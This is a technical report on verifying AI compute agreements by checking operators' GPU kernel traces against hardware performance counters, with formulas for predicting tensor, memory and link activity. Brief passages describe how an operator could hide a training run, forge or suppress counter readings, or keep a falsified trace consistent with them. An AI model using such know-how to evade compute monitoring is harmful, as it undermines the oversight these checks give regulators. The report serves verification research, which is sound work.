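# Cross-checking software traces against GPU hardware performance counters

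## Kernel traces, hardware counters and the claim being checked

AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many small calculations in parallel. The software driving a GPU can log each operation it sends to the chip, and circuits on the chip count events such as busy cycles and bytes moved. Someone with both records can use the log to estimate what the counts should be, then compare the estimates with the actual counts.

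Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run inference (using a finished model to answer requests) but restricts training (making a new model or changing an old one). The company that runs the chips, the operator, has to show an outside body, the verifier, what its GPUs did last month. It hands over a kernel trace, a software log of the operations the GPUs ran, in which every entry is for serving a chatbot. The verifier also has readings from the same GPUs' hardware performance counters for the same period. If the log is accurate and complete, the readings have to be consistent with it. If the operator trained a model on some nights and left those entries out, the counters should show matrix arithmetic at times when the log shows none.

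No such agreement exists, but the example stays close to a published draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The same chips can run both training and inference, so monitoring them starts with telling the two apart. Article VII of the draft lists methods for this, including inspectors, cameras, power measurements, the operator's declaration of what its chips ran, and reruns of declared workloads. If these methods give too little assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, so an honest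 operator wants a convincing test about as much as the verifier does.

A hidden run could reach these thresholds with a few chips or a small share of a large facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 NVIDIA H100 chips at 50 percent utilisation would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same utilisation, a facility with 10,000 H100s could reach the higher threshold in about four months using one percent of its capacity.

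*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A kernel trace is a kind of declaration. Comparing it with hardware counters is relevant to both checks, because the counters run whether or not anyone declares the work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the data centre would keep a registry of chip activity, and the verifier would confirm it and then determine whether enough chip-hours are unaccounted for to fit a prohibited run. Few proposals spell out how to confirm the registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include reruns of declared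 workloads.

### Inside the GPU

A GPU consists mainly of identical processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), connected to a pool of fast memory. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* gives 132 SMs for the H100 and 148 for the newer B200. A program running on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, starts work on the GPU by launching a kernel. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the company's programming guide, defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might add two lists of numbers. A launch starts many threads, often millions, which all execute the same code on different pieces of data. The threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on a single SM, which handles its threads in groups of 32 called warps. An SM can hold a limited number of warps at once, and occupancy is the share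 of that limit in use.

Each SM also contains tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices and do most of the computation in AI work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in the GPU's main memory (DRAM) and loaded into the SMs each time a kernel needs them, unless a copy is still in one of the chip's small caches. When a model is too large for one GPU, developers spread it over several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs.

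### Training and serving

Most of the arithmetic in either workload has the form *Y = XW*. *X* has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *W* is a matrix of weights. If *X* is *m* by *k* and *W* is *k* by *n*, the product takes about 2*mkn* operations.

Training repeats a step with three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and the software measures how far its predictions were off. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, and it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. One multiplies the error signal by the transpose of *W*, which carries the signal back to the previous layer. The other multiplies the transpose of *X* by the error signal, which gives the gradient used to change *W*. Each product takes another 2*mkn* operations. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass therefore requires about twice the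 computation of the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times the computation of running the model on them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone hiding a training run. The third part, the optimizer update, changes every weight, which involves little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. GPUs that train a model together usually have to exchange gradients as well.

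Serving needs only forward passes, which run in two phases. During prefill the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, so *m* can run to thousands. During decode it produces tokens one after another, and *m* is just the number of requests the server handles together. The value of *m* affects the arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. With two-byte weights and *m* small compared with *k* and *n*, the intensity is roughly *m*. A batch of 32 requests in decode therefore performs about 32 operations per byte, while a 2,000-token prompt in prefill performs around a thousand. As a result, prefill tends to keep the tensor cores busy, while decode mostly keeps the memory busy.

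Prefill and the forward pass of training are nearly the same computation and can use the same kernels, so a verifier can't tell from one matrix multiplication in a trace whether it was part of inference or training. The surrounding kernels differ, with long stretches of decode in inference and gradient products and optimizer updates in training.

### The trace and the counters

PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing and running models, includes a profiler that produces kernel traces. The model's code calls an operator, such as a linear layer, and the operator makes one or more launch calls from the CPU. CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for tracing tools, gives each launch call an ID number and records the same number for the kernel it starts on the GPU, along with the kernel's start and end times. The profiler writes these events to a file. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads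 on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) presents a tool that uses them to reconstruct the full chain from operator to launch call to kernel. The tool matches a launch call to the operator whose time span contains it, and a kernel to the launch call with the same number.

The main fields of a single kernel record, as NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel9* documents them, are these:

| Field | Content |
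|---|---|
| Name | The kernel's function name |
| Start and end | Timestamps in nanoseconds |
| Device and stream | The GPU, and the queue on it in which the kernel ran |
| Grid and block size | The number of thread blocks, and of threads in each |
| Registers and shared memory | The on-chip storage that the kernel takes up, which limits occupancy |
| Correlation ID | The number linking the kernel to its launch call |

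This record does not include tensor shapes (the *m*, *k* and *n* above), which belong to the operator. According to PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020), the profiler saves them only if the user asks for them, with some slowdown. The profiler can also add a FLOP figure, but it calculates this from a formula rather than measuring it, and only for matrix multiplications and two-dimensional convolutions.

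Kernel names can contain a lot of information about the computation. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) includes the example `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`. Someone who knows NVIDIA's CUTLASS library can recognize this as a single-precision matrix multiplication that processes its output in tiles of 128 by 32. The "simt" means that it uses the SM's ordinary arithmetic units, not the tensor cores. A verifier who believes the name should expect no tensor core activity from that kernel, but the name is only text in a log. Other names are less helpful because PyTorch's compiler often fuses several operators into one kernel with a generated label.

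Ordinary traces are also far from complete, because engineers make them to find slow code and a sample is enough for that. The training traces in *TorchTraceAP* (2025), a dataset of performance faults, cover two or three steps each. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports several gigabytes of trace data per workload from sampling 50 to 100 training iterations. An agreement would need an unbroken log from thousands of GPUs over months, since any gap would leave the operator's activity in that period undeclared. Timing is also a problem. The GPUs in the second study did not share a clock, so it could not compare start times across GPUs and had to use durations.

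A hardware performance counter is a register on the chip that goes up when a certain event happens. Monitoring software reads it at intervals and gets a total, or an average such as the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. A GPU may run thousands of kernels in a second, and the reading for that second combines them all without identifying any of them. In its CUPTI documentation, NVIDIA distinguishes tracing, which collects timestamps and descriptions of each activity, from profiling, which collects performance metrics.

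Chu and Li's system matches counter values to individual kernels and then to PyTorch operators, but it has to rerun the whole workload four to eight times, once for each group of counters. An engineer tuning a model can do that, while a data centre serving live customers cannot. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tool, DCGM, can run alongside live work, but Chu and Li note that it does not attribute its readings to kernels. The verifier should therefore expect to have a detailed kernel log without counter values, along with counter readings that are not attributed to individual kernels.

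### The cross-check

Cross-checking a trace means calculating the counter values it implies and comparing them with the readings. For one counter on one GPU over one second, the prediction is the sum of what each kernel in the trace for that second should have added to the counter.

As a rough example, suppose the trace lists 1,000 multiplications of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in 16-bit precision over one second. Each takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴. An H100's tensor cores can do just under 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so they should have been busy for about 14 percent of the cycles. A counter reading of 60 percent would mean that the GPU did matrix work missing from the trace, or that the listed shapes are wrong. A reading of 5 percent would mean that some of the listed work never ran.

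In practice, predictions are ranges, because a trace doesn't determine details such as how often the caches avoided an access to main memory. The feasible set of the declared computation contains every combination of counter values it could produce. The trace passes if the readings fall inside that set in every interval.

The operator claims that the listed kernels ran as described, that nothing else ran, and that together they amount to inference. The cross-check addresses only the first two claims. A complete and truthful trace of a training run would pass it, and the verifier would catch the violation by reading the trace. In workload classification, by contrast, an observer has no declaration and guesses the type of work from the readings alone, as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does. Scher and Thiergart think classification from measurements such as power use is likely to be difficult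 against a determined state, though more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code. A trace gives the verifier much more information, because it provides a specific prediction to test against the readings.

### Tenants and operators

The value of a match between the trace and the counters depends on who could have altered each record. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only its own software, while the provider controls the host machine's operating system, the layer that divides the machine among customers, and the hardware. The tenant can submit any trace it likes, but the provider reads the counters, so the two records come from different parties. The greater worry with tenants is that one will split a large run among several providers to stay under a reporting threshold. Catching this depends on each provider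 being able to tell what ran on its own chips.

A hardware operator owns or runs the chips and controls the whole software stack, including the drivers through which readings leave the GPU. One example is a data centre under an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that the party behind such a data centre may be a well-resourced state. In this case, the party with a motive to falsify the trace also handles the counter readings. Monfared and colleagues write that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's results for this case therefore depend on hardware that stops the operator from tampering with counter values or feeding invented ones to the monitor. Without such protection, an operator who can alter both the trace and the readings only has to keep them consistent.

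## What each GPU counter measures

NVIDIA's software usually averages GPU counts over time and over the whole chip before reporting them. Even if the reading is accurate, a verifier has to know exactly what went into that average before comparing it with a trace.

### Three levels of detail

NVIDIA provides information about a GPU's activity at three levels of detail. The least detailed comes from NVML, the management library behind the command-line tool nvidia-smi, which reports power, temperature, clock speed, memory in use and GPU utilization. According to the *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute, GPU utilization is the percentage of time during which a kernel was running, and it can stay high while the GPU stalls. If one small kernel ran on a single SM of an H100 for a whole second, GPU utilization for that second would be 100 percent even though the other 131 SMs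 were idle.

The profiling fields in DCGM are more informative, because they come from hardware performance counters and cover separate parts of the chip. Since October 2022, NVML has had its own version of these fields through an interface called GPM, which works on H100s and newer GPUs. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared GPM with nvidia-smi using four weeks of readings from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. GPM's measure of SM activity followed the GPUs' power draw, a sign of their physical activity, much more closely than nvidia-smi's GPU utilization figure did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.79. Profiling fields are also the readings a verifier is most likely to get from a working data centre.

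Developer tools such as CUPTI and Nsight Compute provide the most detail and can count instructions, cache misses and bytes for a single kernel. NVIDIA warns in its CUPTI documentation that collecting events this way makes kernels run one at a time, in addition to the reruns that Chu and Li's system needed. These tools are therefore better for testing a sample of the declared work than for watching all of it. They also need the same counter hardware as DCGM, so DCGM has to pause and returns blank values while they run. Wassermann and colleagues observed no such conflict with GPM.

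### The profiling fields

*Profiling* and *Field Identifiers*, both in NVIDIA's DCGM documentation, define the fields below. The numbers in brackets are DCGM's identifiers, which are more reliable than the names because the names differ between the two documents.

| Field | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine activity (1001) | Share of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engines was busy | How much of the chip was busy |
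| SM activity (1002) | Share of time in which an SM had at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | Whether the warps were computing or waiting |
| Occupancy (1003) | Warps present on the SMs, as a share of the maximum | What the warps were doing |
| Tensor activity (1004) | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | Number format, matrix shapes, which SMs did the work |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity (1006 to 1008) | Share of cycles in which the SMs' ordinary units for 64-, 32- or 16-bit arithmetic were active | All work on the tensor cores |
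| DRAM activity (1005) | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from main memory | The direction of the data, and traffic that stayed in the caches |
| PCIe bytes (1009, 1010) | Data sent and received over PCIe, the connection to the CPU and other devices | What the data was |
| NVLink bytes (1011, 1012) | Data sent and received over NVLink | What the data was |

Graphics engine activity also covers the compute engines, so it applies to AI work despite its name. It is close in meaning to the coarse GPU utilization figure, and would be 1 for the single-SM kernel above.

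SM activity depends on how many blocks a kernel has as well as how long it runs. In NVIDIA's example of a GPU with N SMs, a kernel with N/5 blocks that runs for the whole interval produces an SM activity of 0.2, and so does a kernel with N blocks that runs for a fifth of the interval. The number of threads per block does not affect the value. Warps waiting for data from memory count as active, so a GPU can have an SM activity near 1 while doing very little arithmetic. NVIDIA considers a value of at least 0.8 necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the GPU.

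The kernel record in a trace lists the block size, registers and shared memory that limit occupancy, so the verifier can calculate an upper limit on each kernel's occupancy. But occupancy is a poor measure of how much work the GPU did. NVIDIA notes that higher occupancy helps kernels limited by memory bandwidth but does not necessarily help those limited by arithmetic.

### Tensor activity and the other arithmetic units

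Tensor activity is the most useful field for detecting undeclared training, since most of the arithmetic in training runs on the tensor cores. A value of 1 means that the SMs issued a tensor instruction every other cycle for the whole interval. Lower values are ambiguous. NVIDIA lists three situations that all give a tensor activity of 0.2, and adds that any combination of them could do the same. It suggests using SM activity to help tell them apart. The table shows what the other fields should be in each case, assuming a constant clock and no other work on the GPU:

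| Situation | Graphics engine activity | SM activity | Tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the SMs work at the full tensor rate for the whole interval | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All SMs work at a fifth of the full rate for the whole interval | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All SMs work at the full rate for a fifth of the interval | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SM activity alone does not distinguish a few SMs working all the time from all SMs working briefly, but adding graphics engine activity does. This helps tell workloads apart. During decode, every SM may have warps while the tensor cores mostly wait for memory. A short burst of dense matrix work, from prefill or a training step, could give the same tensor activity if the GPU was idle for the rest of the second. Real intervals usually mix several kinds of work, so SM, graphics engine and tensor activity together narrow down the possible explanations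 but do not identify a single one.

The main tensor field also combines different number formats. DCGM has separate fields for some of them, which NVIDIA names after the chip's instructions: HMMA for 16-bit floating-point numbers, IMMA for integers and DFMA for 64-bit numbers. The Kempner Institute lists another for 8-bit floating-point numbers on GPUs that support that format. A verifier needs this breakdown to estimate how many operations a GPU performed, because an H100's tensor cores do twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

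NVIDIA specifies that the FP16 field excludes HMMA instructions, so despite its name it omits the 16-bit arithmetic done on the tensor cores. Language models do most of their arithmetic this way, so a GPU training one in 16-bit precision could have FP16 activity close to zero. The ordinary units handle the operations around the matrix products, such as normalisation and the optimizer's weight updates. *Profiling* describes the FP32 unit as also doing integer arithmetic, so some of its activity may come from, for example, calculating memory addresses. The newer field list includes a separate integer field.

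The instruction rate that a value of 1 represents depends on the field. For FP32 and FP16, it is one instruction every two cycles. For FP64 on Volta, an NVIDIA chip generation from 2017, it is one every four cycles. The verifier therefore has to convert each field before adding them together to get total arithmetic.

### Memory traffic and links between chips

DRAM activity can in theory reach 1, but NVIDIA gives about 0.8 as the practical maximum. Multiplying DRAM activity by the peak bandwidth gives a rough estimate of the data moved per second. An A100 GPU has a peak of 1,555 GB per second in NVIDIA's example, so a DRAM activity of 0.5 for one second corresponds to roughly 780 GB.

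That total combines reads and writes. The GPM version doesn't separate them either, since NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* defines it as the percentage of the theoretical maximum bandwidth in use. Separate figures would help distinguish decode, which mostly reads weights and writes little, from an optimizer update, which reads every weight and writes a new value back, because both could produce the same DRAM activity.

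To calculate a ratio of reads to writes, the verifier needs counters from the developer tools. CUPTI has one counter for the sectors (blocks of 32 bytes) that the GPU reads from main memory and another for those it writes. Nsight Compute reports the same quantities in bytes. In *How to compute dram__bytes_read.sum & dram__bytes_read.sum*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports both figures for multiplying a 32,768-by-2,048 matrix by a 2,048-by-32,768 one. The GPU wrote 2.14 GB and read 2.43 GB. The result has about 1.07 billion entries and takes up 2.15 GB at two bytes per entry, almost exactly the amount written. The two input matrices take up only 0.27 GB at the same precision, but the GPU read nine times as much. A reply explains that the counters measure physical transfers and include overhead, such as rereading data that has left the cache. DCGM's DRAM activity would have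 combined the predictable writes with the much less predictable reads.

Nsight Systems, a developer tool that records activity along a timeline, is an intermediate option. In another forum thread, *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?*, a user points out that it reports the read bandwidth of an H100's main memory separately. But it gives this as a percentage of the peak, and a reply confirms that byte counts are available only when Nsight Compute profiles a particular kernel or range of code. A verifier could estimate the bytes read by multiplying the percentage by the peak bandwidth and the length of each sample.

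These counters exclude data that stayed in the caches. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a synthetic load generator kept an A100's tensor activity at about 0.93 while DRAM activity was 0.000, presumably because all the data fitted in on-chip storage. A large language model has to load its weights from DRAM, so its DRAM activity would be much higher.

The PCIe and NVLink fields count sent and received data separately. NVIDIA defines the directions from the GPU's side, so copying data from the GPU to the CPU's memory counts as sending. The fields are averages over the sampling interval, so transferring 1 GB within a one-second interval gives 1 GB per second whether the transfer lasted the full second or a few milliseconds. Traffic to GPUs in other servers often passes through a network card connected by PCIe, so a verifier looking for gradient exchanges should check both the PCIe and NVLink fields.

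NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether the NVLink figures include protocol headers, the addressing and control information sent with the data. The figures exclude headers according to *Profiling* but include them according to *Field Identifiers*. For PCIe, both documents describe the figures as including headers. A verifier could settle the NVLink question for a given GPU and driver by sending a known amount of data over NVLink and reading the counter.

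### Averages over an interval

DCGM reports the profiling fields once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* gives a similar limit for GPM, which calculates its values from two samples that should be more than 100 milliseconds apart. A single decode step may be shorter than these intervals, taking only a few tens of milliseconds. NVIDIA describes the metrics as interval averages, "not a kernel trace".

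A short burst of activity between two readings still affects the average. Wassermann and colleagues explain that GPM calculates its metrics from counters that add up events continuously, so it does not miss spikes in load. A 10-millisecond burst at full tensor activity would raise a one-second average by 0.01. The verifier would have the right total but would not know when in that second the burst happened. When a user requests fields that the hardware cannot collect together, DCGM alternates between them and estimates each from a sample, so its measurements are less complete.

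Newer versions of NVIDIA's software also provide the underlying counts. Wassermann and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that users could not retrieve these directly, but both *Field Identifiers* and *GPM Enums* now list them. They include the total number of elapsed SM cycles, the number in which the tensor cores were active and the number of bytes sent over PCIe. NVIDIA describes GPM's versions as totals "since reboot". Subtracting one reading from a later one gives the total for the period between them. If a monitoring system failed for an hour, the verifier could still calculate the number of tensor-active cycles in that hour, provided that nobody had restarted the GPU. GPM's list has no running total for DRAM, so a gap in those readings would be permanent.

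### From activity to operations

Rules on training usually set limits in operations, while tensor activity is a share of cycles. To convert one into the other, multiply:

*operations = a × N × r × f × t*

Here *a* is the tensor activity, *N* the number of SMs, *r* the number of operations that one SM's tensor cores can do per cycle in the number format used, *f* the average clock frequency and *t* the length of the interval. The chip's specifications give *N* and *r*, but *f* varies because GPUs lower their clocks to stay within power and temperature limits.

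In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a load generator multiplies 16-bit matrices on an A100 for ten seconds and reports about 253 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), while DCGM reports a tensor activity of about 0.93. NVIDIA's specifications give the A100 a peak of 312 TFLOPS. Multiplying the activity by that peak gives 290 TFLOPS, which would overestimate the work by about 15 percent.

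A lower clock probably explains the gap. The peak figure assumes 1,410 MHz, and a clock of about 1,230 MHz would account for the whole difference. NVIDIA does not give the clock speed during the run, but another example in the same document supports this inference. In that example, the load generator runs on an A100 split into two 42-SM partitions and reaches about 108 TFLOPS on each at a tensor activity of 0.95, which implies a clock of about 1,320 MHz. With 84 SMs active instead of 108, the chip would have used less power and could have kept a higher clock.

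The partitioned run also shows that *N* can change. Both partitions had a tensor activity of 0.95, but DCGM reported about 0.82 for the whole GPU because the partitions used only 84 of the 98 SMs available on an A100 in this mode. A verifier who assumed the usual 108 SMs would calculate the wrong number of operations from the whole-GPU reading.

An error in the assumed clock speed could make an honest operator look dishonest. In the earlier example of an H100 running 1,000 matrix multiplications in a second, the predicted tensor activity of 14 percent assumed the full clock speed. At a clock speed 20 percent lower, the same work would take up about 17 percent of the cycles. A verifier who did not correct for this would conclude that the GPU had done 25 percent more matrix work than the trace listed.

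Idle periods cause a related problem. Wassermann and colleagues found that SM activity could be higher than GPU utilization, even though no SM can be active while the whole GPU is idle. This happens because GPU utilization is a share of time, while SM activity is a share of cycles. Suppose a GPU works for 30 seconds at 1,980 MHz, then sits idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. Most of the minute's cycles fall in the first half, so if every SM was active during that half, SM activity for the minute would be 0.85, not 0.5. Tensor activity behaves the same way. The formula still works if *f* is the average clock over the whole minute, about 1,160 MHz, but using the working clock of 1,980 MHz would overestimate the operations by 70 percent. When Wassermann and colleagues corrected their SM readings for clock changes and idle time, the average difference from Nsight Compute fell from about 28 percentage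 points to 2.

DCGM has a field for the SM clock, but infrequent readings can miss changes between them. The running totals avoid this problem because the verifier can multiply the number of cycles the tensor cores were active by the operations per cycle, without using the clock speed. It is unclear from NVIDIA's brief descriptions whether these totals are sums or averages over the SMs, so the verifier would first have to test them with a known load.

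### AMD and Google chips

Other manufacturers' counters differ in ways that affect the cross-check. *Performance Counters*, on AMD's GPUOpen site, lists separate counters for bytes read from and written to video memory on RDNA4 graphics chips. A verifier could use these to calculate the read-write ratio, which DCGM does not provide, but RDNA4 is not the Instinct line that AMD sells to data centres, and the available counters vary with the hardware. *Fake Runs, Real Fixes* (Zarkadas, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes work on an unnamed Google accelerator, presumably a tensor processing unit (TPU). Google's profiling tool reports metrics for each high-level operation in the compiled program, such as a matrix multiplication, which makes them easier to match to declared work than a GPU-wide average. Profiling tools can usually record only a few counters at once. To get more detail, Zarkadas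 and colleagues recorded the instructions of production models and replayed them in a simulator left over from designing the chip, which calculated how busy each unit was. A manufacturer with such a simulator could in principle also use it to predict counter values from an operator's records.

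## Predicting counter values from a kernel trace

A verifier can predict many counter readings without a chip designer's simulator, using simple arithmetic on the operations each kernel performed and the bytes it moved. Some predictions should match the reading exactly, while others only set a minimum or maximum.

### Finding the tensor shapes

The calculation starts with the tensor shapes. If the profiler saved them, the verifier can look them up using the correlation ID in each kernel's record. Otherwise, the verifier has to get them from a description of the workload. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of traces for comparing AI hardware and software, requires a "workload card" with every trace. The card lists the model, batch size, sequence length, number format and how the software divides the model among GPUs. The example card describes a training run of Llama-3.1-8B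 with a batch size of 4 and sequences of 8,192 tokens.

NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* shows how to derive matrix shapes from such a description (GEMM means general matrix multiplication). Its example model has 24 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden size. The model processes 31 sequences of 512 tokens together, so *m* is 15,872 for every product in the forward pass. Each layer has four large weight matrices. Multiplying by one of them, which is 4,096 by 12,288, takes 2 × 15,872 × 4,096 × 12,288, or about 1.6 × 10¹², operations. Multiplying by all four takes 6.4 × 10¹². The backward pass brings the total to 1.9 × 10¹³ per layer, or 4.6 × 10¹⁴ for the whole model.

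A *k*-by-*n* matrix contains *kn* weights, so 2*mkn* is two operations per weight per token. As a shortcut, a forward pass through a model with *P* parameters takes about 2*PT* operations for *T* tokens, and a training step takes about 6*PT*. The 24 layers in NVIDIA's example have about 4.8 billion weights, so for 15,872 tokens the shortcut also gives 6 × 4.8 billion × 15,872 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

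Adding up the operations kernel by kernel takes more work than using a formula but is less prone to error. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA staff, describes a training job on 288 GPUs whose software calculated its operation count from a formula. The formula used a width of 2,048 numbers for certain layers that were actually 512 wide, which inflated the count about threefold. Someone working from the shapes in a trace would have used the right width.

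The trace also offers a partial check on the shapes. A matrix kernel divides its output into rectangular tiles and normally assigns one block of threads to each. In *WaveTune*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the number of tiles for an *m*-by-*n* output as *m* divided by the tile height, times *n* divided by the tile width, with both quotients rounded up. A 4,096-by-4,096 output with 128-by-128 tiles should therefore have 1,024 blocks, and a record with 200 would contradict the declared shape. This check doesn't work for persistent kernels, which are common on recent NVIDIA chips, because they often launch only as many blocks as there are SMs and have each block process many tiles.

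### Operations and tensor-active cycles

The tensor cores perform a fixed number of operations per cycle, so dividing an operation count by that number gives the number of busy cycles. According to Pedersen and colleagues, each SM of an H100 can do 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so all 132 SMs together can do 540,672. The 4,096-by-4,096 multiplication from the earlier example therefore takes about 254,000 cycles with every tensor core busy.

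The tensor cores' maximum clock for this format is 1,830 MHz, which gives the chip a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS). Pedersen and colleagues note that the rest of the SM can run at up to 1,980 MHz, so using the SM's maximum clock would overestimate the peak by 8 percent. Using the 1,979 TFLOPS listed on NVIDIA's H100 product page would be a bigger mistake. Lockwood explains in *peak flops* that NVIDIA doubles the figure to account for structured sparsity, where two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. Most models use dense matrices, and for these the doubled figure would make the predicted tensor activity half what it should be.

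### Bytes, arithmetic intensity and the roofline

To multiply an *m*-by-*k* matrix by a *k*-by-*n* matrix, a kernel has to read both and write the result. At two bytes per number, this moves at least 2(*mk* + *kn* + *mn*) bytes. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, that is about 101 MB.

Dividing the operations by these bytes gives the arithmetic intensity, for which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* has this formula:

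*intensity = mnk ÷ (mk + kn + mn)*

The square matrices above have an intensity of about 1,365 operations per byte.

To find out whether arithmetic or memory limits a kernel, the verifier compares the kernel's intensity with the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations and move 3.35 TB per second, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. A kernel with an intensity below 295 is memory-bound, meaning that the tensor cores spend part of the time waiting for data, and one with a higher intensity is compute-bound. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer's intensity is 315 for a batch of 512, which makes it narrowly compute-bound on an H100, and 1 for a batch of one.

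The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009, expresses this as a limit on speed:

*operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak rate) and (intensity × memory bandwidth)*

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then becomes flat. Kernels often run well below this limit. NVIDIA gives small kernels as an example, which don't have enough parallel work to keep either the memory or the arithmetic units busy.

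The trace already lists when each kernel started and ended, and the verifier can use the roofline to show that a listed time is impossible. If the trace had the 4,096-by-4,096 multiplication finishing in 50 microseconds, the GPU would have had to run at almost three times its peak rate. The roofline also limits which combinations of readings are possible. A kernel with an intensity of 30 cannot keep the tensor cores busy for much more than a tenth of the time at full clock speed, because the memory can't deliver data fast enough. If a trace contains only kernels like this and the measured tensor activity is 0.6, the trace must be wrong or incomplete.

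### Bytes sent between GPUs

GPUs working on the same model exchange data through collective operations, in which every GPU in a group takes part. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* gives approximate formulas for the data each GPU moves when the group passes it around in a ring. Here *n* is the number of GPUs and *S* is the size of the full tensor in bytes:

| Operation | Result | Bytes sent per GPU |
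|---|---|---|
| All-gather | Each GPU starts with one piece of a tensor and ends with all of it | *S*(*n* − 1)/*n* |
| Reduce-scatter | The group adds up its tensors, and each GPU keeps one piece of the sum | *S*(*n* − 1)/*n* |
| All-reduce | The group adds up its tensors, and each GPU gets the whole sum | 2*S*(*n* − 1)/*n* |

In a ring, each GPU receives as much data as it sends. NVIDIA's figure for all-reduce, *S*(4*n* − 4)/*n*, is twice the one in the table because it includes data in both directions. The verifier should compare each of DCGM's two NVLink fields with the one-way figure in the table.

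The collectives in a trace depend on how the software divides the model among GPUs. In fully sharded training, each GPU stores only a piece (a shard) of the weights. The GPUs use an all-gather to assemble the weights for the forward pass, another for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter to combine the gradients. With tensor parallelism, which both training and inference can use, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix and computes part of every layer's output. The GPUs then combine these parts, usually with an all-reduce.

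### Adding up an interval

To predict a reading, the verifier adds up the operations of all kernels that ran during the interval. If a kernel ran across a boundary, the verifier can divide its operations in proportion to the time on each side. Few kernels last more than several milliseconds, so this introduces little error in a one-second reading, as long as the timestamps in the trace and the counter record are aligned. The predicted tensor activity is then:

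*tensor activity = total operations ÷ (number of SMs × operations per SM per cycle × average clock × length of interval)*

This is the earlier conversion formula, rearranged. Pedersen and colleagues recorded the clock of an H100 while the GPU repeatedly multiplied 16,384-by-16,384 matrices. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz. At that average, the GPU's peak is about 731 TFLOPS instead of 989, so the same amount of work per second uses a 35 percent larger share of the available cycles.

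For DRAM traffic, the verifier divides the total bytes by the peak memory bandwidth and the length of the interval. The memory has a separate clock, which normally stays constant under load. For NVLink traffic, the verifier divides the total bytes only by the length of the interval, because DCGM reports this traffic in bytes per second.

SM activity depends on how evenly the blocks fill the chip. In an example from NVIDIA's matrix multiplication guide, an A100 has 108 SMs and each can run one block at a time. A kernel with 108 blocks keeps every SM busy until it finishes. One with 117 blocks needs a second round that uses only nine SMs, so it takes almost twice as long and its average SM activity is 117/216, or about 0.54. The verifier can calculate each kernel's SM activity from the grid size in the trace, then weight it by the kernel's duration to get the average for the interval.

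### Exact predictions and bounds

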